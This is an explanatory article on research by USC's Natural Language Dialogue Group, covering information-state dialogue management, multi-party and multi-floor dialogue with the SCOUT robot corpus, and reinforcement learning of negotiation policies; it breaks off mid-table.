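# The Natural Language Dialogue Group at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies

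## The group and the information-state approach

The Natural Language Dialogue Group studies how people converse and builds computer systems that can hold a conversation. It has worked since 2000 at the Institute for Creative Technologies, a research center of the University of Southern California (USC). Bathurst (2026), in *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans*, describes the institute as a US Army University Affiliated Research Center. The institute gives the group's primary goal as creating "computational models of purposeful communication between individuals". Researchers can use such a model to analyze what people said in a recorded conversation and how the parts of the conversation were connected, or they can build it into an artificial agent that talks with people. Some of the group's agents are virtual humans, animated characters that perceive, speak and act in a simulated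 scene.

David Traum, who received a doctorate in computer science from the University of Rochester in 1994, leads the group with co-leaders Kallirroi Georgila, Ron Artstein and Anton Leuski. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *People* page also lists two other staff members, Alesia Gainer and Carla Gordon, and two graduate students. The institute's undated biography, *David Traum*, describes a larger group of seven PhDs, four students and four other researchers. The institute lists five current projects: SCOUT, on spoken dialogue between people and robots; a simulation in which one person works with a team of robots as a wildfire nears a town; characters made from recordings of real people, which answer questions in those people's absence; a training simulation for Army first responders to victims of sexual assault; and work on numerical representations of dialogue context.

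Members of the group have also helped run SIGDIAL, the international special interest group on discourse and dialogue, whose annual meeting began as a workshop in 2000 and became a conference in 2009. When LuperFoy (1998) announced the new body in *Special Interest Group for Discourse and Dialogue*, Traum was its vice president and worked at the University of Maryland. He won the presidency in the 2003 election and took over in 2004, according to his *Report on SIGDIAL Activities* (Traum, 2004). Georgila was vice president from 2017 to 2019, according to her own list, *Organizer and Senior Committee Roles, and Appointments*. Members elected nobody from the group in 2019, 2021, 2023 or the latest election, in 2025 (SIGdial, 2025). Artstein and Gainer were the local organizers of the 2016 conference in Los Angeles and are two of the six editors of its *Proceedings of the 17th Annual Meeting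 of the Special Interest Group* (2016). Traum is a founding editor of the journal *Dialogue and Discourse*, which SIGDIAL endorses, and Georgila has been an associate editor since 2019.

### What one exchange involves

In *Computational Approaches to Dialogue*, Traum uses a small example to show how much goes on in even the simplest conversation. A travel system asks "Where do you want to go?" and the user answers "Boston." Each utterance performs a dialogue move, which is its function in the conversation, such as asking or answering. The move is distinct from the wording, so "to Boston, please" would be the same answer. The dialogue manager is the part of the system that keeps track of the conversation and decides what to do next.

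Choosing what to say next is hard for the system because the speech recognizer may have got the city wrong. People in conversation build up common ground, which is what they take one another to know and accept. Grounding is how they establish that they have understood something said and can now treat it as common ground. Traum lists eleven things the system could say after "Boston", and they differ mainly in how they handle grounding. "When would you like to go?" continues the conversation and implies that the system understood, but gives the user no way to tell which city it recognized. "When would you like to go to Boston?" also continues the conversation, and lets the user notice and correct a wrong city. "Did you say Boston?" uses a whole turn to check. "Boston or Austin?" is suitable when the recognizer rates both cities as likely, and "Please repeat that" when its results are very uncertain.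 Confirming the city within another question saves time if the system recognized it correctly, but if it did not, the user may miss the error or find it awkward to correct.

A dialogue manager can choose sensibly among these only if it has a record of the questions it has asked, its interpretation of the user's speech, its confidence in that interpretation, and the information it still needs.

### The five parts

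Researchers call that record an information state. The approach named after it came out of TRINDI, an EU-funded project on task-oriented instructional dialogue, rather than the institute. Traum took part in the project through the universities of Gothenburg and Edinburgh. He and Staffan Larsson of Gothenburg described the approach in a journal article, *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit* (2000). They wanted to find out which ways of building a dialogue manager worked best, but existing managers differed so radically, and were parts of such different systems, that nobody could compare them in a principled way. They therefore proposed a common form, with five parts, in which a designer could write down any theory of dialogue.

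The designer first chooses the *informational components*, which are what the record should contain. These can include common ground, beliefs, intentions, obligations and a model of the user. *Formal representations* are the data structures that hold them. If the system stores its intended actions in a stack, it can reach only the most recent one, whereas a queue gives it the oldest and an open list gives it any of them. The components and their representations describe the conversation at a single moment.

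The other three components describe how the information state changes. *Dialogue moves* group the many things people can say by the changes they make to the information state, so a theory needs only as many kinds of move as there are kinds of change. *Update rules* specify changes to the information state and the conditions for making them. The system uses some of these, the selection rules, to choose its own moves. An *update strategy* determines which rules to apply when several are applicable. The system might take the first applicable rule and repeat until none is left, go through all the rules in order, or choose by probability. Larsson and Traum warn that rules written for one strategy may need changes under another.

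### The Malvern example

Their worked example is a cut-down version of a theory by the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, with only two dialogue moves, ask and answer. The information state is a record with a private half and a shared half:

```
private:   beliefs                      a set of propositions
           agenda                       a stack of actions
shared:    beliefs                      a set of propositions
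           questions under discussion   a stack of questions
           latest move                  a dialogue move
```

A stack works like a pile of plates. To push an item is to put it on top, and to pop an item is to take the top one off. The rule that deals with the system's own questions, in slightly plainer notation, is this:

```
integrateSysAsk
   conditions:  the latest move is ask(system, Q)
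                the top of the agenda is raise(Q)
   effects:     push Q onto the questions under discussion
                pop raise(Q) off the agenda
```

In the article, the user is the asker in the opening condition, which looks like a mistake because the system is the asker in both the rule's name and the example.

Suppose the only item on the system's agenda is to find out where the user wants to go (question D). A selection rule matches *raise(D)* on the agenda and picks an ask move, and the system says "Where do you want to go?" Both conditions of the rule above now hold, so D leaves the private agenda and becomes a question under discussion, which both parties can take for granted. The user says "Malvern". Another rule checks that Malvern is a possible answer to the topmost question, pops that question and adds the answer to the shared beliefs.

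| Point in the exchange | Agenda | Latest move | Questions under discussion | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system speaks | raise(D) | none | none | none |
| System has asked, no update yet | raise(D) | ask(system, D) | none | none |
| After integrateSysAsk | empty | ask(system, D) | D | none |
| User has answered, no update yet | empty | answer(user, Malvern) | D | none |
| After the answer rule | empty | answer(user, Malvern) | none | the user wants to go to Malvern |

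"Malvern" counts as a claim about a destination because D is on top of the stack of questions when the user says it. By itself, the name could also refer to where the user lives.

People also answer questions that nobody has asked. In a Swedish travel-agency recording, the agent asks which month the customer wants to travel in, and the customer gives a date and adds "as cheap as possible", though no question about price is under discussion. GoDiS, an experimental system from Gothenburg that extends the example theory, handles this by keeping a longer-term plan alongside the agenda. One rule searches the plan for a question to which the user's words would be a relevant answer, and moves it from the plan to the questions under discussion. The ordinary answer rule can then apply, and the system will not ask about price later. If the user opens with "flights to paris", before there is a plan,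 GoDiS first looks for a task whose plan contains questions that those words would answer.

GoDiS also represents grounding by where it stores information in the record. In its optimistic version, the system immediately treats what it has said as shared, but keeps a copy of the earlier shared state so that it can revert if the user did not understand. A cautious version holds new information in a temporary field until the user acknowledges it.

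Traum worked on a different design, EDIS, with Colin Matheson and Massimo Poesio at Edinburgh. EDIS groups new material into units and keeps each unit outside the common ground until an acknowledgment merges it in. Its shared record includes obligations, and the system forms intentions to speak partly to meet them. In GoDiS, a participant answers a question because it is open, whereas in EDIS the person addressed answers because they are obliged to respond. When one of the institute's virtual humans negotiates against a user, it does not share the user's goals, so helpfulness cannot explain why it responds. Traum uses obligations to explain this instead. The group later extended such records to conversations among several speakers.

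The TRINDI partners wrote TrindiKit, a software toolkit, to make designs like these easy to build. A developer must supply a definition of the information state, at least one module of update rules with an algorithm for applying them, and a control module that decides when each part of the system runs. Speech input, language generation and databases attach through fixed interfaces. Other partners used the toolkit to recast an older route-planning system, Autoroute, and to build MIDAS, which stores the conversation as a logical structure and uses theorem provers to test some of its rules' conditions.

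### Finite-state and plan-based managers

In 2000 the usual practical choice was a finite-state dialogue manager, in effect a flow chart in which each state permits certain moves and each move leads to another state. Such a manager is easy to build and guarantees that every required step happens in order, but the only information it keeps is its position on the chart. Traum gives the example of a flight system whose chart puts the departure city before the destination. A user who answers the departure question with "from Los Angeles to Miami" may still have to answer the destination question, because the chart leads there next. The designer can add a separate state for every combination of things the user might already have supplied, but the number of combinations doubles with each item, so three items need eight states and ten need more than a thousand. An information state records both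 cities, so the system does not need to ask for either.

At the other extreme, a plan-based manager treats utterances as actions with preconditions and effects on what people believe and want, and it works backwards from a goal to the utterances that would achieve it. It can replan when circumstances change. It can also run the same reasoning in reverse to infer a user's goal and help with it, even when the literal request was narrower. Critics found such systems opaque because much of their behavior was hidden in procedures and there was no clear account of what the planning operations meant.

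Larsson and Traum argue that the information-state approach can represent both flow-chart and plan-based models of dialogue. A flow chart is the special case in which the information state contains only the number of the current state, and each arrow on the chart becomes an update rule. Converting an information state into a flow chart may be impossible, because an information state need not be finite. An information state can also include beliefs, intentions and plans, and the rules that act on them are explicit, so a designer can read and change them.

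The argument is sound within limits, but it makes the approach more a notation for theories of conversation than a theory itself. GoDiS and EDIS use conflicting accounts of why people answer questions, and the framework is compatible with both. Its value therefore depends on whether researchers compare the theories they write in it. Larsson and Traum showed that such comparisons were possible and left evaluation of the systems and the toolkit as a next step.

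### Who writes the rules

The main practical objection is that somebody has to write the rules and plans by hand, and a system that books flights can't help a person find a lecture room. Much of the work can be reused in other domains, which partly answers the objection. The rule integrateSysAsk applies to any question in any domain, and the rules for answers, for grounding and for questions that the user answers unasked are just as general. The knowledge specific to flights is in the plan and the database, and Larsson and Traum recommend keeping such knowledge explicit and separate so that a designer can reuse or replace it.

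That reduces the work, but for each new domain someone must still write the plans, decide what counts as a relevant answer to each question, and connect the words people use to the moves the rules expect. GoDiS interpreted users by spotting keywords and replied from templates, and a developer has to prepare both. Alternatively, a program can learn from data, or from practice with simulated users, which move to make, an approach Georgila has contributed to.

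Larsson has since looked to large language models for help with the labor. Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025), in *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs*, presented a new implementation of the approach, called SISU, at a conference in Gothenburg. They concede that writing domains by hand can take a great deal of time and money, and that the formalism is hard for subject experts who are not programmers. The core of SISU is similar to that described in the 2000 article. It has a private agenda, a shared stack of questions under discussion and a rule named *integrate_sys_ask*, which pushes a question onto the stack if the system spoke last and asked it. The rule no longer checks the agenda. SISU adds statecharts, which are flow charts that allow nested states and several states at once, to handle fast, routine behavior such as turn-taking.

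The new element is the division of labor between a language model, which drafts the domain description before any user arrives, and hand-written rules, which run the conversation. A developer gives the model the type definitions and some sample dialogues. In the example application, a user asks where a lecture will take place, and the plan for answering is to find out which course, find out which day, and look up the room. The rules already handle users who answer out of order or volunteer information, so the model only needs to draft a default plan, not every path a conversation might take. Maraev and colleagues prefer this to the more common method of letting a language model talk to users behind "guardrails", because nobody can guarantee that guardrails will always hold. Under their method, a language model may still interpret what the user says, and can make errors there, but it does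 not decide what happens next.

SISU is good evidence that researchers still find the approach worth implementing after 25 years. Maraev and colleagues have no data yet on whether it serves users better than a language model conversing freely. They call their examples toy examples and, as Larsson and Traum did in 2000, list evaluation as future work.

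## Dialogue with several speakers and across separate channels

A travel system with one user can treat everything the user says as addressed to it, and either can speak when the other stops. When there are three or more participants, a listener has to decide whether a remark was meant for them, who else can hear it, and whose turn it is to reply. If people nearby are holding a second conversation, the listener also has to decide which conversation the remark belongs to, because the same words can answer a question in one and mean nothing in the other.

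The group worked on these problems in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a virtual-reality simulation for training Army platoon leaders. The user plays a lieutenant and faces a curved screen eight feet tall that shows a village in Bosnia, where one of the platoon's vehicles has crashed into a civilian car and injured a boy. The lieutenant talks aloud to a sergeant, a medic and the boy's mother at the scene, who are all virtual humans. Another unit is calling for help over the radio, so the lieutenant must choose between sending troops there and keeping them to secure a landing zone for a medical helicopter.

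A Hollywood writer scripted sample scenes with advice from Army experts. Traum's *Ideas on Multi-layer Dialogue Management for Multi-party, Multi-conversation, Multi-modal Communication* uses one of them to show what the characters would have to handle. The lieutenant asks the sergeant whether the injuries are serious. The sergeant looks at the medic and nods, which gives the medic the turn to speak. The medic reports that the driver has a cracked rib and begins to describe the boy, then glances at the mother and says only that they need a helicopter quickly. The medic changes the answer because the mother can hear it, even though nobody has spoken to her.

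### The layers of the model

Traum kept the information-state approach but split the record into layers, each with its own dialogue moves and rules. Besides update and selection rules, a layer has recognition rules for inferring moves from what people say and do, and realization rules for turning a chosen move into words, gestures or both. A speaker can make moves in several layers with one utterance. The table shows how the layers apply to "Sergeant, secure a landing zone", an example order from *Negotiation over Tasks in Hybrid Human-Agent Teams for Simulation-Based Training* (Traum, Rickel and colleagues, 2003).

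| Layer | What it records | In the case of this order |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Who can reach whom, and whether by sight, voice or radio | The sergeant is within earshot; the other unit is not |
| Attention | What each character is attending to | The sergeant is attending to the lieutenant |
| Conversation: participants | Speakers, addressees and overhearers | The lieutenant addresses the sergeant; the medic and the mother may overhear |
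| Conversation: turn | Who has the right to speak | The sergeant may now reply |
| Conversation: initiative | Who is steering | The lieutenant |
| Conversation: grounding | What the participants have established as understood | Nothing yet, until the sergeant responds |
| Conversation: topic | What is relevant | Securing the landing zone |
| Conversation: rhetorical connections | How one piece of content bears on another | A later remark may give a reason for or against the order |
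| Social commitments | Obligations, and claims that speakers stand behind | Once he has understood, the sergeant must carry out the order |
| Negotiation | Where each character stands on a proposed action | The lieutenant is committed to it |

Each conversation has its own set of the six components, so the sergeant can talk to the lieutenant and then to the squad leaders without mixing up what is under discussion. Social commitments are separate from any single conversation, so a promise to the lieutenant still binds the sergeant after they stop talking.

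In the village, names, glances and radio channels help show which conversation a remark belongs to, but a stream of text messages has fewer clues. Pal, Leuski and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Approaches to Conversation Disentanglement*, compared programs that sort such a stream into separate conversations. They scored the programs by F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). GPT-4o did poorly without further training. A fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini did about as well as small models trained from scratch, with scores reaching 74.4% for links between messages and 45.3% for whole conversations recovered perfectly. Models that used more information about the structure of the stream did better. The two OpenAI models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

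### From an order to an action

The sergeant's program compares the meaning of the lieutenant's words with the actions in its model of the task, looking for one with the same agent, event and object. If it finds no match, the sergeant can ask for a repair. An order that he has not understood does not oblige him to do anything except respond to the failure. Once the two have grounded it, its effect depends on what kind of move it was:

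| Move | Effect on social commitments | Speaker's stance toward the action |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The speaker is committed to what was said | Varies with "could", "should" or "must" |
| Question | The addressee must address it | None |
| Suggestion | None, though the action becomes the topic | Mentioned |
| Request | The addressee must consider it and give feedback | Committed |
| Order, from a superior only | The addressee must perform the action | Committed |

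The possible stances, from most to least favorable, are committed, endorsed, mentioned, not mentioned, disparaged and rejected. The negotiation layer stores each stance with the reason for it, the time, and the audience who witnessed it.

In the task model, each step has a team member responsible for performing it. A step can also have someone with authority over it, who must give permission before the responsible person acts. The team can count on an action only if the person with authority has at least endorsed it and the responsible person has committed to it. Here the sergeant is responsible for the landing zone and the lieutenant has authority over it.

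The lieutenant's order therefore authorizes the action. The sergeant also intends to do it, but his plan has another step first, so under the rules he makes a counterproposal, "Sir, first we should secure the assembly area." This is recorded as disparaging the landing zone for now and endorsing the assembly area. When the lieutenant says "Secure the area" and the sergeant answers "Yes sir", both conditions for action are met.

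However, only the lieutenant has witnessed that commitment, and securing the area takes the whole team. The sergeant calls the squad leaders together, tells them what he wants and gives each squad its position. He has the authority in these exchanges, and they have the responsibility. The squad leaders don't reply, but they show that they have heard, understood and accepted by moving their squads into place. Once the area is secure, the sergeant has a squad leader send a team to secure the landing zone. He does not ask the lieutenant again, because the original authorization still stands.

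In another example, the lieutenant orders two squads forward. The sergeant says this is a bad idea because it would split their forces, and proposes sending one squad to scout the route. When the lieutenant repeats the order, the sergeant replies "Against my recommendation sir" and carries it out, since he has already made his case and is still obliged to obey. If a subordinate had repeated a request, the rules would favor pointing out that they had already discussed it.

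The sergeant's objections are meant to teach trainees what to weigh when choosing a plan. He ranks alternative plans by their likelihood of success and their side effects, then gives the most important reason for his preference. In 2003, Traum and colleagues had little evidence that this worked. The task model covered 40 actions, and Army cadets had negotiated some tasks successfully in pilot sessions, but nobody had yet run a careful study with many users.

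### Commitments, bargaining and lies

In this model, a speech act changes only the participants' commitments, whereas in many earlier theories it directly changed what they believed, wanted or intended. If the sergeant says that the area is secure, he is publicly committed to that claim whether or not he believes it. The lieutenant may infer that he does believe it, but only by assuming that the sergeant is sincere. A program that automatically took speakers to believe what they assert would have no consistent way to record a lie.

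The reluctant sergeant shows the same separation without being dishonest. He is committed to sending two squads forward but still judges the plan unfavorably.

Later characters from the institute had more reason to keep their views to themselves, and the gap between what they say and what they think is part of the exercise. In the SASO (stability and support operations) scenario, the trainee plays an Army captain who tries to persuade a doctor to move a clinic. A later version added a village elder to the negotiation. Neither character is under the captain's command, so the captain has to offer terms and earn their trust. Tactical questioning, in which a soldier interviews a civilian for information, required characters who could withhold what they knew. One of them, Hassan, answers, evades or lies depending on how the interviewer treats him.

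### Two floors

Everyone in the Bosnian village square can hear the lieutenant and the sergeant. In other settings, orders often pass through people who can hear both ends of a chain to people who can hear only one. Traum, Henry and colleagues call this multi-floor dialogue in *Dialogue Structure Annotation for Multi-Floor Interaction*. A floor is a channel with its own participants. Dialogue is multi-floor when the floors serve the same overall purpose and share some content, but differ in who takes part and how they take turns. Somebody who texts a friend about dinner during a meeting is on two floors but not in a multi-floor dialogue, because the two conversations serve different purposes.

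Traum (2022) gives a restaurant example in *Multifloor Dialogue Structure*. A customer asks for a cheeseburger and a small Coke, the server says that there is only Pepsi, and the customer accepts. The server then calls "one cheeseburger one pepsi" to the kitchen, so the kitchen staff hear the final order but not the correction that led to it.

The group and the US Army Research Laboratory studied such dialogue in experiments where a participant, called the Commander, explored a building through a remote robot, counting doorways, shovels and shoes. The connection was too poor for live video. The Commander gave instructions by voice and received text messages, still photos on request, and a map that the robot's laser scanner built up as it moved.

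Most of the experiments were Wizard-of-Oz studies in which two hidden people played the robot. The Dialogue Manager listened to the Commander, typed the replies, and passed workable instructions in simpler words to the Robot Navigator, who drove with a joystick. The Commander and the Robot Navigator could not hear each other. Splitting the job reduced each operator's workload and kept the Robot Navigator from relying on intuition about what the Commander meant.

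Traum and colleagues divide these dialogues into transaction units. A unit contains the message that expresses an intention and every later message, on any floor, that helps to fulfill it. Each utterance after the first in a unit is related to an earlier one. In an expansion, a speaker continues or corrects their own words. A response comes from another participant on the same floor, and a translation carries content to a different floor. In the example below, the Commander's floor is on the left and the Robot Navigator's is on the right.

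| Line | Floor | Sender | Message | Unit | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Commander | "move to where you see the first cone" | A | Starts the unit |
| 2 | Left | Dialogue Manager | Asks which object this is | A | Requests clarification of 1 |
| 3 | Left | Commander | Specifies the red cone on the right | A | Clarifies, in response to 2 |
| 4 | Right | Dialogue Manager | "move to face the cone on the right" | A | Translates 3 |
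| 5 | Left | Dialogue Manager | "executing..." | A | Acknowledges 3 as under way |
| 6 | Left | Commander | "take another picture" | B | Starts the unit |
| 7 | Right | Robot Navigator | "done" | A | Acknowledges 4 as done |
| 8 | Left | Dialogue Manager | "done" | A | Translates 7 |
| 9 | Right | Dialogue Manager | "image" | B | Translates 6 |
| 10 | Right | Robot Navigator | "image sent" | B | Acknowledges 9 as done |
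| 11 | Left | Dialogue Manager | "sent" | B | Translates 10 |

The Robot Navigator never learns that the first instruction was unclear. The Commander asks for a picture while the robot is still moving, so unit B begins before unit A ends. A program that cut the transcript into consecutive blocks would get both units wrong. The relations also show that "done" in line 8 is a relayed report. The Dialogue Manager can say it only because of line 7, which the Commander did not hear.

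In the first 60 dialogues, 48% of the 2,230 units consisted of a single clear instruction that was passed on, carried out and reported back. Another 26% followed the same pattern with a series of instructions. In 11%, the instruction needed repair, and the participants usually repaired it. The units still took 644 different forms when every relation was counted.

### SCOUT and its hidden operators

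Lukin, Bonial and colleagues (2024) released the full collection as SCOUT, the Situated Corpus of Understanding Transactions. It contains 278 dialogues by 93 Commanders, with 89,056 utterances, 5,785 images and 30 maps. The dialogues last about 20 minutes and come from four experiments. In the first, the Dialogue Manager typed every message. In the second, the Dialogue Manager chose most messages from buttons based on the earlier typed ones, which made the exchange faster. The third, which supplied 188 of the dialogues, replaced the real robot and building with simulated copies. In the fourth, a program replaced the human Dialogue Manager, but a person still drove the robot.

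The program used speech recognition and a classifier trained on the earlier dialogues to choose what to send to each floor. In tests on recorded dialogues from the third experiment, it chose the right response 61% to 75% of the time, depending on how it was trained. More than half of its wrong choices would still have moved the conversation forward.

Live users seem to have found the program harder to talk to than a human Dialogue Manager. In 30 dialogues with the program, Commanders used 320 different words, compared with 661 to 738 in equally large sets of dialogues with a human Dialogue Manager. The program sent them 24,253 words, more than twice as many as the human operators had sent in any of those sets. It also relied on a speech recognizer that got a quarter of the words wrong. Lukin and colleagues suspect that misunderstandings multiplied and that Commanders fell back on simple phrases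 they expected to work.

This is a reason for caution about the rest of the corpus. Hidden people played the Dialogue Manager in 248 of the 278 dialogues, and people are good at guessing what somebody meant. Those dialogues show how Commanders talk to a robot that understands them well, but are much less informative about how people notice and recover from a machine's mistakes.

In the navigation task, the robot has no interests of its own, nobody disputes the Commander's authority, and neither side gains by deceiving the other. Researchers therefore cannot use the corpus to test the parts of the earlier model that deal with bargaining and insincerity. The corpus also does not show what happens when several go-betweens pass on conflicting accounts. Lukin and colleagues warn that the vocabulary may be specific to the search task.

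ScoutBot, which worked in a simulated building, replaced both hidden people with software. It used an improved version of the automatic Dialogue Manager, and a program that converted each instruction into motion commands replaced the Robot Navigator. A successor, MultiBot, handled several robots in a simulated outdoor area. Other researchers used the corpus's annotations of meaning to direct a real ground vehicle.

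A classifier trained on such data learns which instruction goes with which translation, but some pairings are valid only in the place where they were recorded. One Commander said "turn east ninety degrees" and the Dialogue Manager passed on "turn left 90 degrees", which is right only if the robot is facing south. Another operator translated "go through the doorway directly in front of you" as an instruction to enter the conference room, a name the Commander did not know. Traum describes an extended set of relations that marks such translations so that a program does not learn them as general rules. Researchers applied it to 168 dialogues and found that about 70% of translations were direct and would hold anywhere, while 30% depended on the surroundings or the earlier conversation.

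The share may well be higher for experienced users. Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Variation of Natural Human Commands to a Robot in a Collaborative Navigation Task*, found that ten Commanders at first preferred distances, as in "move forward 3 feet", to landmarks, as in "move to the desk". This preference weakened over time. Commands that use landmarks depend on what is in the room, unlike those that use distances.

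### What the robot and the Commander can both see

*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the Commander and the robot no longer see the same scene. In one exchange, the Commander is looking at a photo the robot took before it moved, and tells the robot to continue down a hallway beneath an overhead light. The robot replies that it sees no such light and offers another picture, which the Commander uses to give a new instruction, to pass to the right of a red bucket.

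The instruction was clearly worded, but the light was no longer common ground. The robot could discover this only by comparing the words with its surroundings before it moved. A hidden operator gave the reply, so the exchange illustrates what an autonomous robot should do but does not show that one can do it.

To help build such a robot, Bonial and colleagues combine six kinds of annotation. Two mark the transaction units and the relations inside them. Two more represent the meaning of single utterances. One of these gives the content, and the other adds what the speaker is doing with it, such as commanding or asserting, along with its timing and whether the robot can complete the action. The last two record why a Commander asked for a photo and which objects the laser scanner had covered on the map. Every dialogue in SCOUT is annotated with units and relations (69,430 relations in total),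 but only 569 sentences have meaning representations.

The robot also recorded video that the Commanders never saw. Programs have difficulty picking out highlights from this video. *AHA* (2025), which tested a method for identifying important moments as a video plays, describes near-total blackouts in dark areas, bursts of static and unpredictable movement in the SCOUT footage. Finding events is also difficult because most methods look for motion, and in this footage the camera moves constantly while the building stays still.

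In *Non-Event Oriented Video Assessments in Long-Form Robot Videos*, Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2026) released sixty of these 20-minute recordings as Video-SCOUT. Their method, NOVA, uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to select frames relevant to an assessment someone needs to make about the place. They tried two models and found a trade-off between precision and recall. A search team would overlook evidence if recall were low and spend time on useless frames if precision were low. Combining NOVA's selections with what a person already knew raised overall recall, so the method looks more promising as an aid to a human analyst than as a replacement. They plan to connect NOVA to dialogue so that people and robots can use the video to prevent misunderstandings.

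## Learning what to say by reinforcement learning

The virtual sergeant objects to some orders because hand-written rules make him do so. Such rules are hard to write, and nobody can guarantee they are the best ones, as Georgila pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning of Two-Issue Negotiation Dialogue Policies* (2013). Her alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program takes part in a great many conversations, receives a score for how each one turns out, and gradually shifts toward the moves that led to high scores.

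### A conversation as a decision problem

The designer first has to describe the conversation as a series of decisions. At each point the conversation is in some *state*, which is what the program records about it, usually a much reduced version of the full information state. The program makes one of the moves available in that state, and the other participant's response produces a new state, with probabilities unknown in advance. The program receives a *reward*, often only at the end of the conversation, which is a number that measures how well it has done.

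Researchers call this a Markov decision process. The next state depends only on the current state and the move, so the state has to include anything that matters from earlier in the conversation. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) called choosing what to include in the state "a task for a skilled system designer".

A dialogue policy maps each state to a move. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a standard way to find such a policy, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after making move a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate:

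```
Q(s, a)  ←  (1 − α) · Q(s, a)  +  α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )
```

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the old estimate.

*Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies* (Georgila, Nelson and Traum, 2014) uses a negotiation simple enough to work through by hand. Two agents divide apples and oranges. Agent 1 earns 300 points for each apple it ends up with and 200 for each orange, and Agent 2 earns the reverse. Every move carries a 10-point penalty.

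Suppose there are four of each fruit, all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. Agent 1 opens by offering three oranges. This costs 10 points and leads to a state whose moves all still have an estimate of zero, so the estimate for the opening offer becomes 0.1 × (−10) = −1. Agent 2 replies by offering all four apples, and Agent 1 accepts. Its reward is 4 × 300 − 10 = 1,190, and there is no later state to add because the conversation is over:

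```
Q(four apples offered, accept)  =  0.9 × 0  +  0.1 × 1190  =  119
```

If the next conversation begins in the same way, the opening offer leads to a state where the best move has an estimate of 119:

```
Q(start, offer three oranges)  =  0.9 × (−1)  +  0.1 × (−10 + 0.9 × 119)  =  8.81
```

Over many conversations, the value of a good ending spreads back to the moves that lead to it. The program must also try moves that look poor, or it might never find the good ones among them. The exploration rate is the fraction of moves it chooses at random.

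### Two agents that learn from each other

Q-learning typically needs thousands of conversations, more than most researchers can hold with people, so they usually use a simulated user. A simulated user for a flight-booking system can be fairly simple, but one for a negotiation has to negotiate too, and building a good one is as hard as building the system's own policy. Researchers can also use recorded conversations, but people talking to a hidden operator or an early prototype behave differently from people talking to the finished system.

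Georgila and colleagues therefore had two agents learn at the same time by talking to each other, without a simulated user or a corpus. Michael English and Peter Heeman had tried this in 2005 with a method designed for a single learner, and had trouble getting the policies to settle. According to *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024), English and Heeman's work was the first use of reinforcement learning in negotiation dialogue.

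Q-learning assumes a stable partner, but here both agents are learning. Early in training, Agent 2 moves almost at random and may turn down an offer of all the oranges, even though that offer is very good for it. Agent 1 then lowers its estimate of the value of making that offer. By the time Agent 2 has learned to accept, Agent 1 may rarely make the offer, because its estimate still reflects Agent 2's earlier behavior. Changes in Agent 1's behavior make Agent 2's estimates out of date in the same way.

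Q-learning can also make this worse by switching moves abruptly. It always picks the move with the highest estimate, so when two estimates are close, a tiny update can change which move it picks. Policy hill-climbing (PHC) keeps the same estimates but also stores a probability for each move. At each step it shifts a little probability toward the move with the highest estimate, so the partner faces a gradual change. With 26 possible moves and a step size of 0.05, that move's probability rises by at most 0.05 per step, and the probability of each other move falls by at most 0.002.

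The "win or learn fast" variant, PHC-WoLF, changes the step size during learning. An agent counts as winning if its current policy has a higher expected payoff than the average of its policies so far. Georgila and colleagues set the step size to 0.05 for a winning agent, which gives its partner time to adapt, and to 0.2 for a losing one. They also ran ordinary PHC with each step size held constant.

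Their negotiation is much simpler than the one over the clinic in the SASO scenario. The agents can only make or accept offers, and a conversation ends after 20 offers from each side. The state consists of the current offer, how often it has been rejected, and whether it has been accepted. Training had five stages, with exploration rates of 95%, 80%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The policies then played each other, and the whole procedure was repeated 20 times.

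The best joint outcome gives Agent 1 all the apples and Agent 2 all the oranges. The table shows how far the agents' rewards were from that outcome, on average, after 100,000 conversations per stage. The best possible figure is 10, the penalty for one move.

| Apples and oranges (of each) | State–move pairs | Q-learning | PHC, step 0.05 | PHC, step 0.2 | PHC-WoLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,720 | 11.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
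| 4 | 6,500 | 15 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 13,320 | 45.4 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 24,500 | 60.8 | 46.1 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| 7 | 41,600 | 95 | 187.8 | 56 | 88.6 |

With longer training, the hill-climbing methods converged at about 125,000 conversations per stage for four of each fruit, 225,000 for five and 350,000 for six. With seven, they had not converged after 400,000, the most that Georgila and colleagues tried, so the results support their conclusion that these methods always converge only up to six. Q-learning converged only on the smallest problems. The variable step size made no significant difference, which surprised them because its inventors had found it better on other tasks.

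How often the agents explored mattered more. Agents that explored 30% of the time throughout had not converged after 225,000 conversations per stage with four of each fruit, or after 400,000 with five.

Q-learning's failure was small. With seven of each fruit, the best deal is worth 2,100 points to each agent, and the average distance of 95 is less than 5% of that. The amount of training needed is a bigger obstacle to using any of these methods with people. Even the four-fruit problem took about 625,000 conversations, and because the agents' preferences never changed, they were learning to reach only one particular deal.

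### Hand-built opponents

Georgila's 2013 study used simulated negotiators instead. Two agents plan a party and must agree on the food and the day, with these rewards:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thai food | 200 | 0 |
| Italian food | 100 | 40 |
| Mexican food | 0 | 80 |
| Friday | 80 | 0 |
| Saturday | 40 | 100 |
| Sunday | 0 | 200 |

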